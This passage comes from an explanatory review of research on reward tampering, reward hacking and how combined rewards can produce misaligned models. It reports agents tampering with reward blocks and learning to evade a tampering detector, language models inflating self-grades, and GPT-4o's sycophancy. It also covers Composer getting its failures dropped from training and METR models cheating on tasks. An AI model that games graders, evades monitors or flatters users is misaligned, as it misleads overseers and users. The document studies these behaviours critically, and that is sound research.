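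Metoyer tried different weights when studying farming, but every run with the reset gave satiation a weight of 1. At a weight of 0.1, an agent that failed could earn at most 0.075, and the relief from each press would be a tenth as large. Perhaps PPO would then learn the task.

### How much weight the study can bear

The study is a single-author preprint that tests one learning algorithm on two related grid tasks. However, each main comparison has 20 seeds, and Metoyer reports that 9 of the 23 hypotheses failed. Metoyer says the predictions for the main experiments were fixed before training, but the times are self-reported, and readers can only check that the files haven't changed since. The code that detected events also had faults, such as missing door events during the first episode in each parallel copy of the environment.

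A follow-up, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026), addresses some of these problems. It uses corrected code, and its predictions were timestamped in a public repository before the search for rewards began.

The new study also replaces the hand-designed reward with one found by search. The agent has four needs: to see new views, pick things up, drop them, and change doors or boxes. Two search methods tuned each need's weight, relief and rate of growth. They scored 240 candidate rewards by how well agents used them to learn two tasks, neither of which had a working reset. Metoyer then retrained agents on DoorKey with one of the two winning rewards, always together with the task reward.

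The registered prediction was based on the rule that learning should collapse if a reset on the first step would yield a positive amount. For the chosen reward, that amount was 0.64. Agents solved the task in 20 of 20 runs without the reset and 4 of 20 with it, and mean success over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136. Agents trained on the task reward alone averaged 0.286, but on different seeds and without a registered test.

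This reward counts only the first pick-up, the first drop and the first door or box change in an episode, because those needs do not return once met. Repeatedly dropping and regrabbing a key therefore gives no further reward. Preventing that kind of farming did not protect against the reset.

The follow-up is by the same author, and its tampering test uses the same algorithm on one task. It makes the effect of the reset more credible, but still lacks a run on the intrinsic reward alone. Experiments by an independent group using another learner would help more than further grid-world experiments from the same project.

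### Language models that set their own grades

Africa and Ting tested a more direct form of access. They trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, single-digit arithmetic, and one-sentence summaries of news articles. An automatic measure scored each summary by its overlap with a reference text.

They compared three conditions:

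- **Control:** the model answers, and an external score sets its reward.
- **Honest:** the model answers and then grades its answer, but the external score still sets the reward.
- **Selfgrade:** the model answers and grades itself in the same way, and its own grade is the reward.

Models may overrate their work even when doing so doesn't raise their reward, so a high self-grade doesn't by itself show an effect of the reward. The selfgrade condition is therefore best compared with the honest condition, which uses the same prompt and differs only in whether the grade counts toward the reward.

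Each training run lasted 500 rounds on 100 repeated examples. On summaries, Llama's reward in the selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed around 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average self-grade minus the average accuracy. On summaries, it was about 0.92 in the selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the honest condition, so much of the inflation occurred without any incentive, and control over the reward was associated with about 0.37 more. On film reviews, where right and wrong are clearer, inflation in the selfgrade condition was only about 0.20.

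Even the 0.37 is hard to interpret, because inflation rises when accuracy falls as well as when grades rise, and the selfgrade condition removes all direct reward for accuracy. A model that stopped improving its summaries would show more inflation even if its grades didn't change. The paper also doesn't state how many training runs each figure is based on. The models had 7 and 8 billion parameters and were trained only briefly, so the exact effect sizes aren't a reliable guide to current frontier models.

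The exploit here is optimal, unlike in Metoyer's grid worlds. Africa and Ting prove that if the reward for honest work is capped below 1, and a tampering action that earns 1 is always available, then tampering is always the better choice. With a cap of 0.20, each honest step earns the agent at least 0.80 less than tampering would. The proof is simple because the model can write any answer and then award itself full marks.

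Mistral's accuracy on arithmetic stayed at 0.75 while it inflated its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat tampering and doing the task as additive sources of reward. That reading is doubtful, because in this condition a correct answer increases the reward only if it leads the model to give itself a higher grade. Mistral may have kept an ability it already had.

The model's own grade is the whole reward, so no rewards are added together. The experiment therefore shows tampering that composition can't have caused, which Metoyer's experiment does not. Composition may still be relevant to tampering elsewhere.

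### Rewards made of blocks

The idea of training neural networks in a world where they can tamper with their own reward goes back at least to *REALab* (2020), a simulated 3D environment. Ordinary simulations send the reward directly from the program to the learner, but REALab stores it in the simulated world as the distance between two blocks. The agent can therefore change the reward it reads by pushing a block.

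In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained agents there to collect apples. Small apples were worth 1, and a large one behind a locked door was worth 10. A standard agent that read its reward from the blocks tampered with them in 78% of episodes and collected apples worth 1.0 on average. An agent that received the true reward directly collected apples worth 14.8 on average. It still disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, which gives a rough estimate of how often agents disturb them by accident.

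The researchers also trained a network to detect the tampering. They penalised the agent when the network flagged possible tampering, and ended the episode when it flagged tampering with high confidence. The network flagged tampering in 98% of episodes when tested on a tampering agent that hadn't trained with it. But an agent that did train with it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time. That agent tampered in 84% of episodes, and did so undetected in 46%.

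In their own solution, decoupled approval, a supervisor scores how good an action is overall, and the agent maximises that score at each step without planning for later rewards. The agent also draws two actions independently from its policy, performs one, and asks the supervisor to score the other.

The second change helps because tampering then raises the scores for both actions equally, on average. Suppose working deserves an approval of 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score arrives at that step. An ordinary agent receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering. A decoupled agent that tampers half the time receives, on average, 1 + 5 = 6 when it asks about working and 0 + 5 = 5 when it asks about tampering, so working still looks better.

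Decoupled agents tampered in 6% or 12% of episodes, depending on the learning algorithm. Agents that also used approval scores and didn't plan, but asked about the action they performed, tampered in 18% or 26%, so much of the improvement came from the approval scores and the lack of planning. According to Uesato and colleagues, these agents threw blocks when they came across them but didn't go looking for them.

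The guarantee holds only if the corruption is the same whichever action the agent asks about, so it would fail if tampering raised only the score for tampering. The experiments also used an unusually good supervisor, a network trained on the true rewards, and each result averages only two seeds. The work is still historically important because Uesato and colleagues believed it was the first experimental study of tampering incentives in agents with neural-network policies. It again shows tampering by an agent that has a single task reward and no added intrinsic one.

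### Would an agent find the access by itself?

In Metoyer's experiments, the reset is one of seven actions, so a random agent finds it almost immediately. Africa and Ting prompt the model for a grade every time. Neither study can show how likely an agent is to discover a route to its reward that nobody pointed out.

REALab comes closer because tampering happens through the simulated physics, not a dedicated button. An agent can even shift a block without touching it directly. But the designers still put the blocks in the room. *REALab* acknowledges that the range of possible tampering is small compared with the real world, and that the blocks are less closely tied to the task than human feedback would be, which makes tampering less likely.

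More recent work has made the exploit harder to find. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), a simulated robot arm earns a hidden bonus of 50 if it keeps its tip inside a small region for 15 steps in a row, as if holding down a button. Random movement is very unlikely to earn the bonus, so the arm typically discovers it only when the target it is meant to reach lies inside the region. The agent therefore finds the exploit by doing its ordinary task, much as Llama's reward may have helped the NetHack agent survive long enough to hallucinate.

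Another task in the same work simulates a faulty sensor on a legged robot. When the robot moves fast and strikes the ground hard, it receives a false bonus equal to ten times the contact force. A rough enough gait triggers the fault, so the agent doesn't need to find a separate button. A standard learner that received the bonus performed worse on the real task than one that didn't.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gives a language model permission to modify the environment that evaluates its answers. The prompt doesn't ask the model to tamper with the evaluator, but the model can make it return high scores whether or not the solutions are correct. The paper doesn't claim that production coding systems normally give models such access. It notes that restricting permissions on the tests would generally be simpler than its own remedy, which intervenes on the model's internal representations.

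## Experiments that change how rewards are combined

Metoyer kept the combined reward fixed and varied the agent's access to it. Other researchers have kept the components fixed and varied the rule for combining them, for example by adjusting the components' weights during training or rescaling each component before adding it. Most of them were trying to improve language models, not to find misalignment by composition. Their results can show it only where they also trained a model on each component alone.

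### Holding each component at a threshold

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. Two reward components compared its line with the one in the original transcript. METEOR measures the overlap in words, synonyms and phrasing. The intent score is 1 if a classifier puts both lines in the same category, such as questions, and 0 otherwise. The ordinary composite reward added the two with fixed weights of 0.5 for METEOR and 1 for intent.

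The researchers first trained on each component alone. Both times, a separate quality score rose and then fell while the reward kept growing. Whether a component is acceptable by itself therefore depends on how long training lasts.

They then plotted quality against both reward scores together and fitted a surface to the points. The surface did not peak where the separate turning points suggested, so how far training can safely push one component seems to depend on the score for the other. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because every point came from an agent trained on only one of the components, and no run reached the predicted peak.

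Moskovitz and colleagues used such turning points as thresholds. In their most successful method, the model stays as close as possible to its original behaviour while each component hits its threshold:

maximise v₀ subject to v₁ = θ₁ and v₂ = θ₂

Here v₀ is the return for staying close to the original model, v₁ and v₂ are the returns on the two components, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the thresholds. A standard technique turns this into a sum with adjustable weights μ₁ and μ₂:

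L = v₀ + μ₁(v₁ − θ₁) + μ₂(v₂ − θ₂)

Training changes the policy to raise L, and adjusts each weight by a small step η in proportion to the remaining gap:

μᵢ ← μᵢ + η(θᵢ − vᵢ)

The threshold for intent was 0.48. If the model scores 0.44, the weight on intent goes up. If it scores 0.52, the weight goes down and can become negative, which turns the reward into a penalty.

Over five seeds, this method reached higher final quality than fixed weights chosen from 10 trial runs. It also held up better when training lasted three times as long. Raising or lowering the thresholds by 10% made the results worse, and thresholds from the joint surface worked better than those found separately.

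The quality score averages measures of text overlap and diversity. Moskovitz and colleagues chose this score because it falls when either reward component is pushed too far, and they say it isn't meant to model human preferences. The experiment therefore shows that the method works on a problem chosen to require it. It doesn't show two sound rewards combining into a bad one, because optimizing either component alone eventually lowered quality.

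Adjusting the weights during training is not the same as finding good weights and fixing them. *ReLOAD* (2023) calls the belief that they are equivalent the "scalarization fallacy". Suppose an agent must average 5 on some component, but its only options score 0 and 10. It has to alternate between them or toss a coin. With fixed weights, either one option is better or the two tie, so the reward never favours the mixture. Some later work still uses the language of constraints but fixes the weights. For example, the derivation in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the result is an ordinary composite reward.

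### Transforming rewards before adding them

In a weighted sum, a very high score on one component can make up for a poor score on another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, wanted to prevent this when combining a reward model for helpfulness with one for harmlessness. For each component, they choose a reference score r_ref that counts as good enough, and replace the reward r with

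u = log σ(r − r_ref), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

For a reward model trained on preferences between pairs, σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that a judge prefers the answer to the reference. Adding the logs of two probabilities gives the log of their product, so if the two judgments are independent, the sum of the transformed rewards is the log of the probability that the answer beats both references.

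Wang and colleagues give an example with two answers:

| | Chance of beating reference A | Chance of beating reference B | Sum of raw rewards | Chance of beating both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced answer | 90% | 90% | 4.39 | 81% |
| Unbalanced answer | 45% | 99% | 4.39 | 45% |

The answers have the same raw sum, but the balanced one has a clearly higher transformed sum. The transformation also shrinks gains at the top of the scale. Going from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of beating a reference adds 2.3 to the raw reward but only 0.009 to the transformed one, so training does little to push the model toward extreme scores.

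The transformation changes the components as well as the rule for adding them. Any two single answers keep their order on each component, but two policies may not if their answers vary. For example, a model that alternates between 4 points above the reference and 4 below has the same average raw reward as one that always matches the reference. After the transformation, the first model averages −2.02 and the second −0.69.

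Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on each component alone and on both together. They scored the results with a larger reward model, which was trained on the same preference data but not used to train the PaLM 2 model. They counted an answer to the combined task as a success if it scored above the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed sum succeeded more often than the best of nine weighted sums, however far the model had moved from its starting point.

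They also compared the two rules without training, by sampling up to 191 answers to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest combined reward. The transformed sum did better again. A failure to learn can't explain this result, so the worse answers came from the weighted sum itself.

The single-component runs also had problems. With raw rewards, the model trained for helpfulness overused lists, and the model trained for harmlessness kept telling people to consult a doctor, therapist or other professional. The transformation reduced both habits. These runs are also imperfect controls because the combined runs used prompts only from the helpfulness data. The study makes a good case that the transformation is a better way to add rewards, but it doesn't establish that the component rewards were sound and the problem came only from adding them.

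### How one component can dominate

Much recent work on language models uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model samples a group of answers to the same question, and the algorithm gives each answer an advantage:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. With several reward components, developers commonly add the scores and then normalize the total, so a component whose scores vary widely can outweigh the others.

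Take three invented answers to a request for a Japanese translation:

| Answer | Accuracy | Readability | Sum | Normalized sum | Each normalized, then added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal translation | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.20 | −1.39 | −0.30 |
| Plain translation | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1.36 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Simple English paraphrase | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 0.93 | −0.16 |

The readability scores are more spread out, so they largely determine the sum, and the English paraphrase scores highest even though it isn't a translation. Normalizing the total doesn't change the order. Normalizing each component first gives both the same spread, and the plain translation then scores highest.

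Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved in *MO-GRPO* that, for uncorrelated reward components and large groups, the correlation between a component and the advantage is the component's standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. If two reward components have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98. Their method, MO-GRPO, normalizes each component before adding them, which makes both correlations about 0.71.

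They tested it on translation, with one component for accuracy and another for readability. The independent measure was how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's translation to the starting model's. These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B translating English into Chinese:

| Training | Accuracy score | Preferred to starting model | Output not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.69 | 50% | 14.7% |
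| GRPO on the sum | 0.62 | 33.2% | 68.7% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.71 | 71.7% | 5.6% |
| GRPO, with a penalty for other languages | 0.70 | 71.5% | 1.2% |
| MO-GRPO, with the same penalty | 0.71 | 74.0% | 0.6% |

Something similar happened in Japanese, where the Llama model trained on the sum gave a simple English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability. The other two models Ichihara and colleagues trained on the Japanese task did not fail so badly. For both, GPT-4o-mini picked the GRPO version over the starting model more often than not, though it rated the MO-GRPO version higher.

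This looks like a case of misalignment by composition, but Ichihara and colleagues don't report the key comparison, a run trained on readability alone. They do report a run on accuracy alone for one of the Japanese tasks, which reached an accuracy score of 0.70, compared with 0.69 for MO-GRPO. Since an English sentence could score 0.99 on readability, a model trained only on readability might well stop translating too. The penalty results also suggest that the problem lies in the readability component, because repairing it nearly eliminated the wrong-language output without any change to how the rewards were added.

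The scale of the components still mattered. In another test, the researchers divided each component by a fixed standard deviation they had measured beforehand, which is equivalent to changing the weights in an ordinary sum. This also prevented the failure.

Normalizing each component can give influence to meaningless differences. In a group of two answers, accuracy scores of 0.700 and 0.701 end up as far apart after normalization as scores of 0.2 and 0.9 would be. Ichihara and colleagues also acknowledge that equal influence may be wrong when one goal matters more than another, such as safety over style.

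### How normalization can erase differences

Suppose two reward components each give 0 or 1, and the model samples two answers per group. In one group, the first answer satisfies neither component and the second satisfies both, for totals of 0 and 2. In another group, the first answer again satisfies neither and the second satisfies only one, for totals of 0 and 1. After normalization, both groups have advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, so an answer that satisfies both components gets no more credit than an answer that satisfies one.

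Like MO-GRPO, *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalizes each component separately, which gives advantages of ±1.41 in the first group and ±0.71 in the second. It then adds a step, rescaling the advantages across the whole batch to keep their size stable.

GDPO does not recover every distinction that GRPO loses. Liu and colleagues describe three answers that score (1, 1, 0) on one reward component and (0, 0, 1) on the other. Each answer's total is 1, so GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. Liu and colleagues say GDPO would avoid this, but with equal weights the non-zero advantages from the two components cancel exactly when added, so every answer still gets zero.

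Erasing differences is a milder problem than domination. In the groups of two, the better answer still gets the positive advantage, so training pushes in the right direction but with the wrong strength. This can make learning slower or less stable without changing which policy is optimal.

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for using at most 4,000 tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes). They also tried giving the length reward only when the answer was correct. The results below are for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition.

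| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Lowering the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of AIME answers over the limit by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. Liu and colleagues attribute the small effect to the length reward being much easier to earn.

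For example, suppose a model solves a problem half the time with a long answer and 30% of the time with a short one. Ignoring normalization, if the length reward has weight w, a long answer earns 0.5 on average and a short one earns 0.3 + w. Short answers earn more at any weight above 0.2, so they still earn more after the weight is lowered from 1 to 0.5. If only correct answers can earn the length reward, a short answer earns 0.3 × (1 + w) on average, which is more than a long answer earns only when w is above about 0.67.

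The main comparisons include no model trained on correctness alone or on length alone. The test also uses the same two criteria as the training, though on new problems. Some designers might accept losing a few points of accuracy in exchange for much shorter answers, so the experiment is better evidence about how to express a priority than about misalignment.

Other groups soon began using GDPO. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) applies it to a model that searches for information, and *APE* (2026) applies it to a model that rewrites prompts for image generators.

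### Learning the combination

Designers may not know in advance whether an added reward will help. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, therefore let a second optimization process decide how to use it. Given a task reward r_task and an auxiliary reward r_aux, their agent trains on

r = φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s) r_task + φ₃(s) r_aux

The three φ terms are learned functions of the state s, and the first also depends on the action a. An inner loop trains the agent on this reward. An outer loop adjusts the φ terms so that the trained agent scores higher on the task reward alone. If the auxiliary reward misleads the agent, the outer loop can set φ₃ to zero or make it negative. The outer loop also favors rewards that work with a low discount factor, because these give the agent more immediate feedback.

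In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and scores up to 500. Gupta and colleagues added a bonus for copying either a good policy or a poor one:

| Combination | Bonus for copying a good policy | Bonus for copying a poor policy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | 498.9 | 9.0 |
| Learned combination | 487.2 | 475.5 |

The learned combination lowers performance only slightly when the bonus is good and keeps the agent from failing when the bonus is bad. A potential-based form of the bonus failed with the good policy and succeeded with the poor one. The usual guarantee for potential-based shaping doesn't apply because the bonus depends on the action.

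Gupta and colleagues leave agents trained on the bonus alone out of this comparison. An agent rewarded only for copying a poor policy would presumably balance the pole badly, so the simple sum fails because one component is bad.

Their test with HalfCheetah, the simulated running task, comes closer to misalignment by composition. It combines a reward for moving forward with a penalty for effort. At the usual penalty, agents trained on the simple sum learned to run. At four times the penalty, only agents with a learned combination of the two made progress. An agent trained on the forward reward alone would presumably run, and one trained only to save effort would presumably stay still, which is harmless. But failing to run is a poor example of misalignment, since the agent did nothing worse than the effort penalty alone would encourage.

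The method also relies on the task reward being correct. In the NetHack case, the task reward was the oracle check, which was flawed. An outer loop would have counted every hallucinated oracle as a success and might have adjusted Llama's reward to produce more of them.

Weights are still set by hand often enough that researchers are looking for replacements. *A Multi-Agent system for Multi-Objective constrained optimization* (Filippini, 2026) treats choosing the weights as a learning problem, separate from doing the task. It addresses computing and networking systems whose priorities change over time.

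### What a change under reweighting shows

If an agent stops misbehaving when the reward weights change, that alone doesn't show misalignment by composition. Giving a bad component less weight can improve behaviour, and so can rebalancing two good ones. A new rule for combining rewards can also change how well the agent learns, such as by altering the size of the updates, even if the optimal policy stays the same.

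A change of behaviour does not rule out tampering either. Suppose honest work earns 3 on component 1 and 6 on component 2. Tampering with the sensor for component 1 earns 10 on that component but leaves no time for anything else. With both weights at 1, tampering earns a total of 10 and honest work earns 9. If the designer lowers the first weight to 0.8, tampering earns 8 and honest work earns 8.4. An agent that maximises its reward will then stop tampering, although the sensor is as vulnerable as before.

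Normalizing or transforming the components can have the same effect. If one answer in a group of eight gets a false reward and the other seven tie, its normalized score on that component is about 2.5, however large the false reward is. The transformed reward of Wang and colleagues cannot exceed zero, so an answer with a falsified score can gain at most 0.69 over one that matches the reference. These limits reduce how much a learner can gain by tampering, but they don't make tampering harder.

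The agent may therefore start tampering again when circumstances change. If honest work becomes harder and its return on component 2 falls from 6 to 4, it yields only 6.4 at the lower weight, while tampering still yields 8.

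## Reports from large language models in training and use

D'Oro suspected that chatbots trained on combinations of rewards could fail as the NetHack agent did. The best-known candidate is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

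### One more reward signal

OpenAI's first, brief explanation was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). Its longer account of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, which means GPT-4o was trained on a composite reward. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

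The update combined several changes, including ones to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believes they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, which likely amplified the shift.

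Nothing in this account suggests that the model interfered with its reward process, so the episode is the clearest reported candidate for misalignment by composition without tampering.

The sycophancy case is still only a candidate for misalignment by composition. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and qualifies the main causal claims with "may", "likely" or "we believe". The company does not publish the reward signals' weights, explain what the primary signal measures or report on a model trained on any one signal. Memory and fresher data aren't rewards, so their effects wouldn't count as misalignment by composition. OpenAI says that memory worsened sycophancy in some cases but that the company has no evidence of a broad effect.

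### Harmless one at a time

OpenAI tests many adjustments independently and then combines them. Each test presumably adds one change to the existing training recipe, which still includes the primary signal, so no reward is tried alone. If so, the claim that each change looked beneficial individually does not imply that each reward was acceptable alone.

Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 10 and a flattering one 7, while user feedback scores them 5 and 9. The old recipe gives the primary signal a weight of 0.8 and user feedback a weight of 0.2. Two proposed changes would each move 0.15 of the weight from the primary signal to user feedback.

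| Recipe | Weight on feedback | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 0.20 | 9.00 | 7.40 |
| Either change alone | 0.35 | 8.25 | 7.70 |
| Both changes | 0.50 | 7.50 | 8.00 |
| Feedback only | 1.00 | 5.00 | 9.00 |

The two changes each pass their own test but together produce flattery. A model trained only on feedback would flatter too, so this is a case of a bad component gaining too much weight rather than misalignment by composition. OpenAI's account fits the first explanation at least as well as the second, because if the primary signal was holding sycophancy in check, something else in the training was pushing towards it.

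User feedback is the obvious possible cause. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) describes a study by Sharma and others in which five AI assistants were consistently sycophantic. The study's human preference data tended to favour answers that matched the user's views over accurate ones. This is indirect evidence about thumbs ratings, because OpenAI collected those from its own users in a different way.

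Studies also differ in the behaviour they examine. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which examines training on human preferences, defines sycophancy as endorsing a user's false belief when the prompt signals that belief, excluding mistakes the model would make anyway. GPT-4o's encouragement of anger and impulsive decisions goes well beyond endorsing false beliefs, so a result about one kind of sycophancy may not apply to the other.

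OpenAI's tests could easily have missed a bad component. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. None of the evaluations OpenAI required before release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

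Users' approval was thus part of both the reward and the test. If people rate flattery too highly, a trial based on whether they like the model will repeat the error. Since no release test measured sycophancy, "beneficial individually" may mean only that each change improved what OpenAI measured.

Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* relays a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but the company overruled it when user trials showed that people kept coming back. OpenAI's own account, in which a few testers had a vague sense that something was off, is more flattering to the company.

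The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which draws on the same newspaper and the Wall Street Journal, adds that researchers showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on the users' choices. If the old training recipe already used these choices, users' approval shaped the model through more than the new thumbs signal. Neither article says how heavily each signal was weighted or what a model trained on only one signal would have done.

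### Does pleasing the rater count as tampering?

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as tailoring their answers "to exploit quirks in the human evaluators". This sounds like the models are influencing the feedback, but it is tampering only if the model breaks a condition the developers relied on.

Human raters can be treated like the language-model judges discussed earlier. If a user clicks thumbs-up because they enjoy the model's praise, the rating is honest, so the model is gaming the reward. If they click because the model falsely assured them that their business plan is sound, and the developer relied on users to know whether an answer had helped them, this is input tampering. A model that gradually made people crave approval would be altering the source of its future ratings, as in Everitt and Hutter's example of social media algorithms that influence users' emotions.

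The timing makes tampering less likely in the GPT-4o case. OpenAI doesn't say when it collected the ratings, but if they came from conversations with earlier versions, nothing the new model wrote during training could change them, just as the NetHack agent couldn't change Llama's preferences. The model could learn to give the kind of answers people had liked, but it had no access to those people, so gaming is the better description. A model could still influence ratings more slowly, over several updates, because users' conversations with one version can supply the ratings that train the next.

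Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has shortened that loop to hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on the responses of people using it for work. The company can release a new version as often as every five hours, so the reward is based on users' reactions to a very recent version of the model.

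Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this gives the model more to exploit, but argue that cheating is also harder to get away with, because real users are trying to get things done. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. The GPT-4o episode is a good reason to doubt that the reward does capture what users want. Live users may notice broken code quickly, but users in OpenAI's trial seemed to like a sycophantic model.

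### A habit traced to one reward

An episode at OpenAI produced better evidence. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

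The investigators then compared training answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The Nerdy reward tended to score the creature answers higher, with a positive difference in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. This suggests that one component rewarded the habit on its own. It doesn't quite prove that the words themselves earned the reward, because an answer that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways.

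OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, yet creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. The company suggests that it spread the habit by reusing the model's outputs as examples for later training. GPT-5.5, which began training before the investigators found the cause, used such words even more, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. A habit that starts in one component can therefore outlast it, so a developer who removes the component and still sees the habit shouldn't rule out that component as the cause.

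OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, so a drop in mentions of goblins in a later model wouldn't show how much each measure contributed. But this account includes a comparison of scores, which the sycophancy account lacks.

### Exploits that reach the grader

Some language models have exploited the system that scores their work. During training, Composer learned to get its likely failures left out of the training data, so that they never earned a negative reward. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't be penalized for code it didn't write. According to Jackson and colleagues, the model's rate of editing would have fallen sharply if nobody had stepped in.

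The second example is gaming, because asking a question is legitimate and the reward made it too attractive. The first is closer to tampering, because the designers presumably assumed that discarded examples would be accidents, and the model produced them systematically. Someone could reply that the rule for discarding examples was just a bad part of the reward as written. Counting the discarded examples as failures fixed the problem, which is compatible with either view.

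Neither example shows misalignment by composition. Part of Composer's reward depends on its edits, so the reward has several parts, but Jackson and colleagues don't report any training runs that used the parts separately.

Outside evaluators have seen related behaviour after training. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. It estimated the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. The estimate depends enormously on how METR scores attempts in which the model cheated:

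| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is based on the observed score without correction, much as training uses the observed reward. The lowest is closer to what METR wanted to measure, but it counts a task as failed even if the model could have solved it honestly. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

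METR found more cheating in one model than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software set-up. It counts both exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids as cheating, so the cheating rate doesn't measure how often a model tampers. METR's examples involve access to information that the task was meant to hide. A model that obtains the expected answer can defeat the purpose of a test without changing the grader. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

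In a separate case in July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand an evaluation's scorer, which is not the same as a training reward.

### Acting on beliefs about the grader

An exploit alone does not show that a model was aiming at its score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, distinguish reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model may skip difficult tests out of narrow habit, without considering the grader, and a reward-seeker may behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

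In one example, the user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt suggested that a grader rewarded even ones. The model returned 4. It did not alter the reward process, so this was reward-seeking without tampering.

To measure the tendency, the researchers train two copies of a model on invented documents. One set of documents describes a grader that rewards a certain coding style and another authority, such as the developer, that wants the opposite style. The second set swaps the two preferences. The researchers then ask both copies for code and calculate

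grader gap = share using the style when the grader favours it − share using the style when the grader opposes it.

If the first copy used the style 90% of the time and the second 20%, the gap would be 70 percentage points. The documents give the developer and the grader opposite preferences so that a model that followed the developer would produce a negative gap. If the documents stated only the grader's preference, a model might adopt that style because it assumed the user wanted it too.

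Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive versions of a model from one of OpenAI's o3 training runs, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued, while the gaps between other authorities stayed small. In a version from late in training, honesty also depended much more on whether the documents described a grader that rewarded it.

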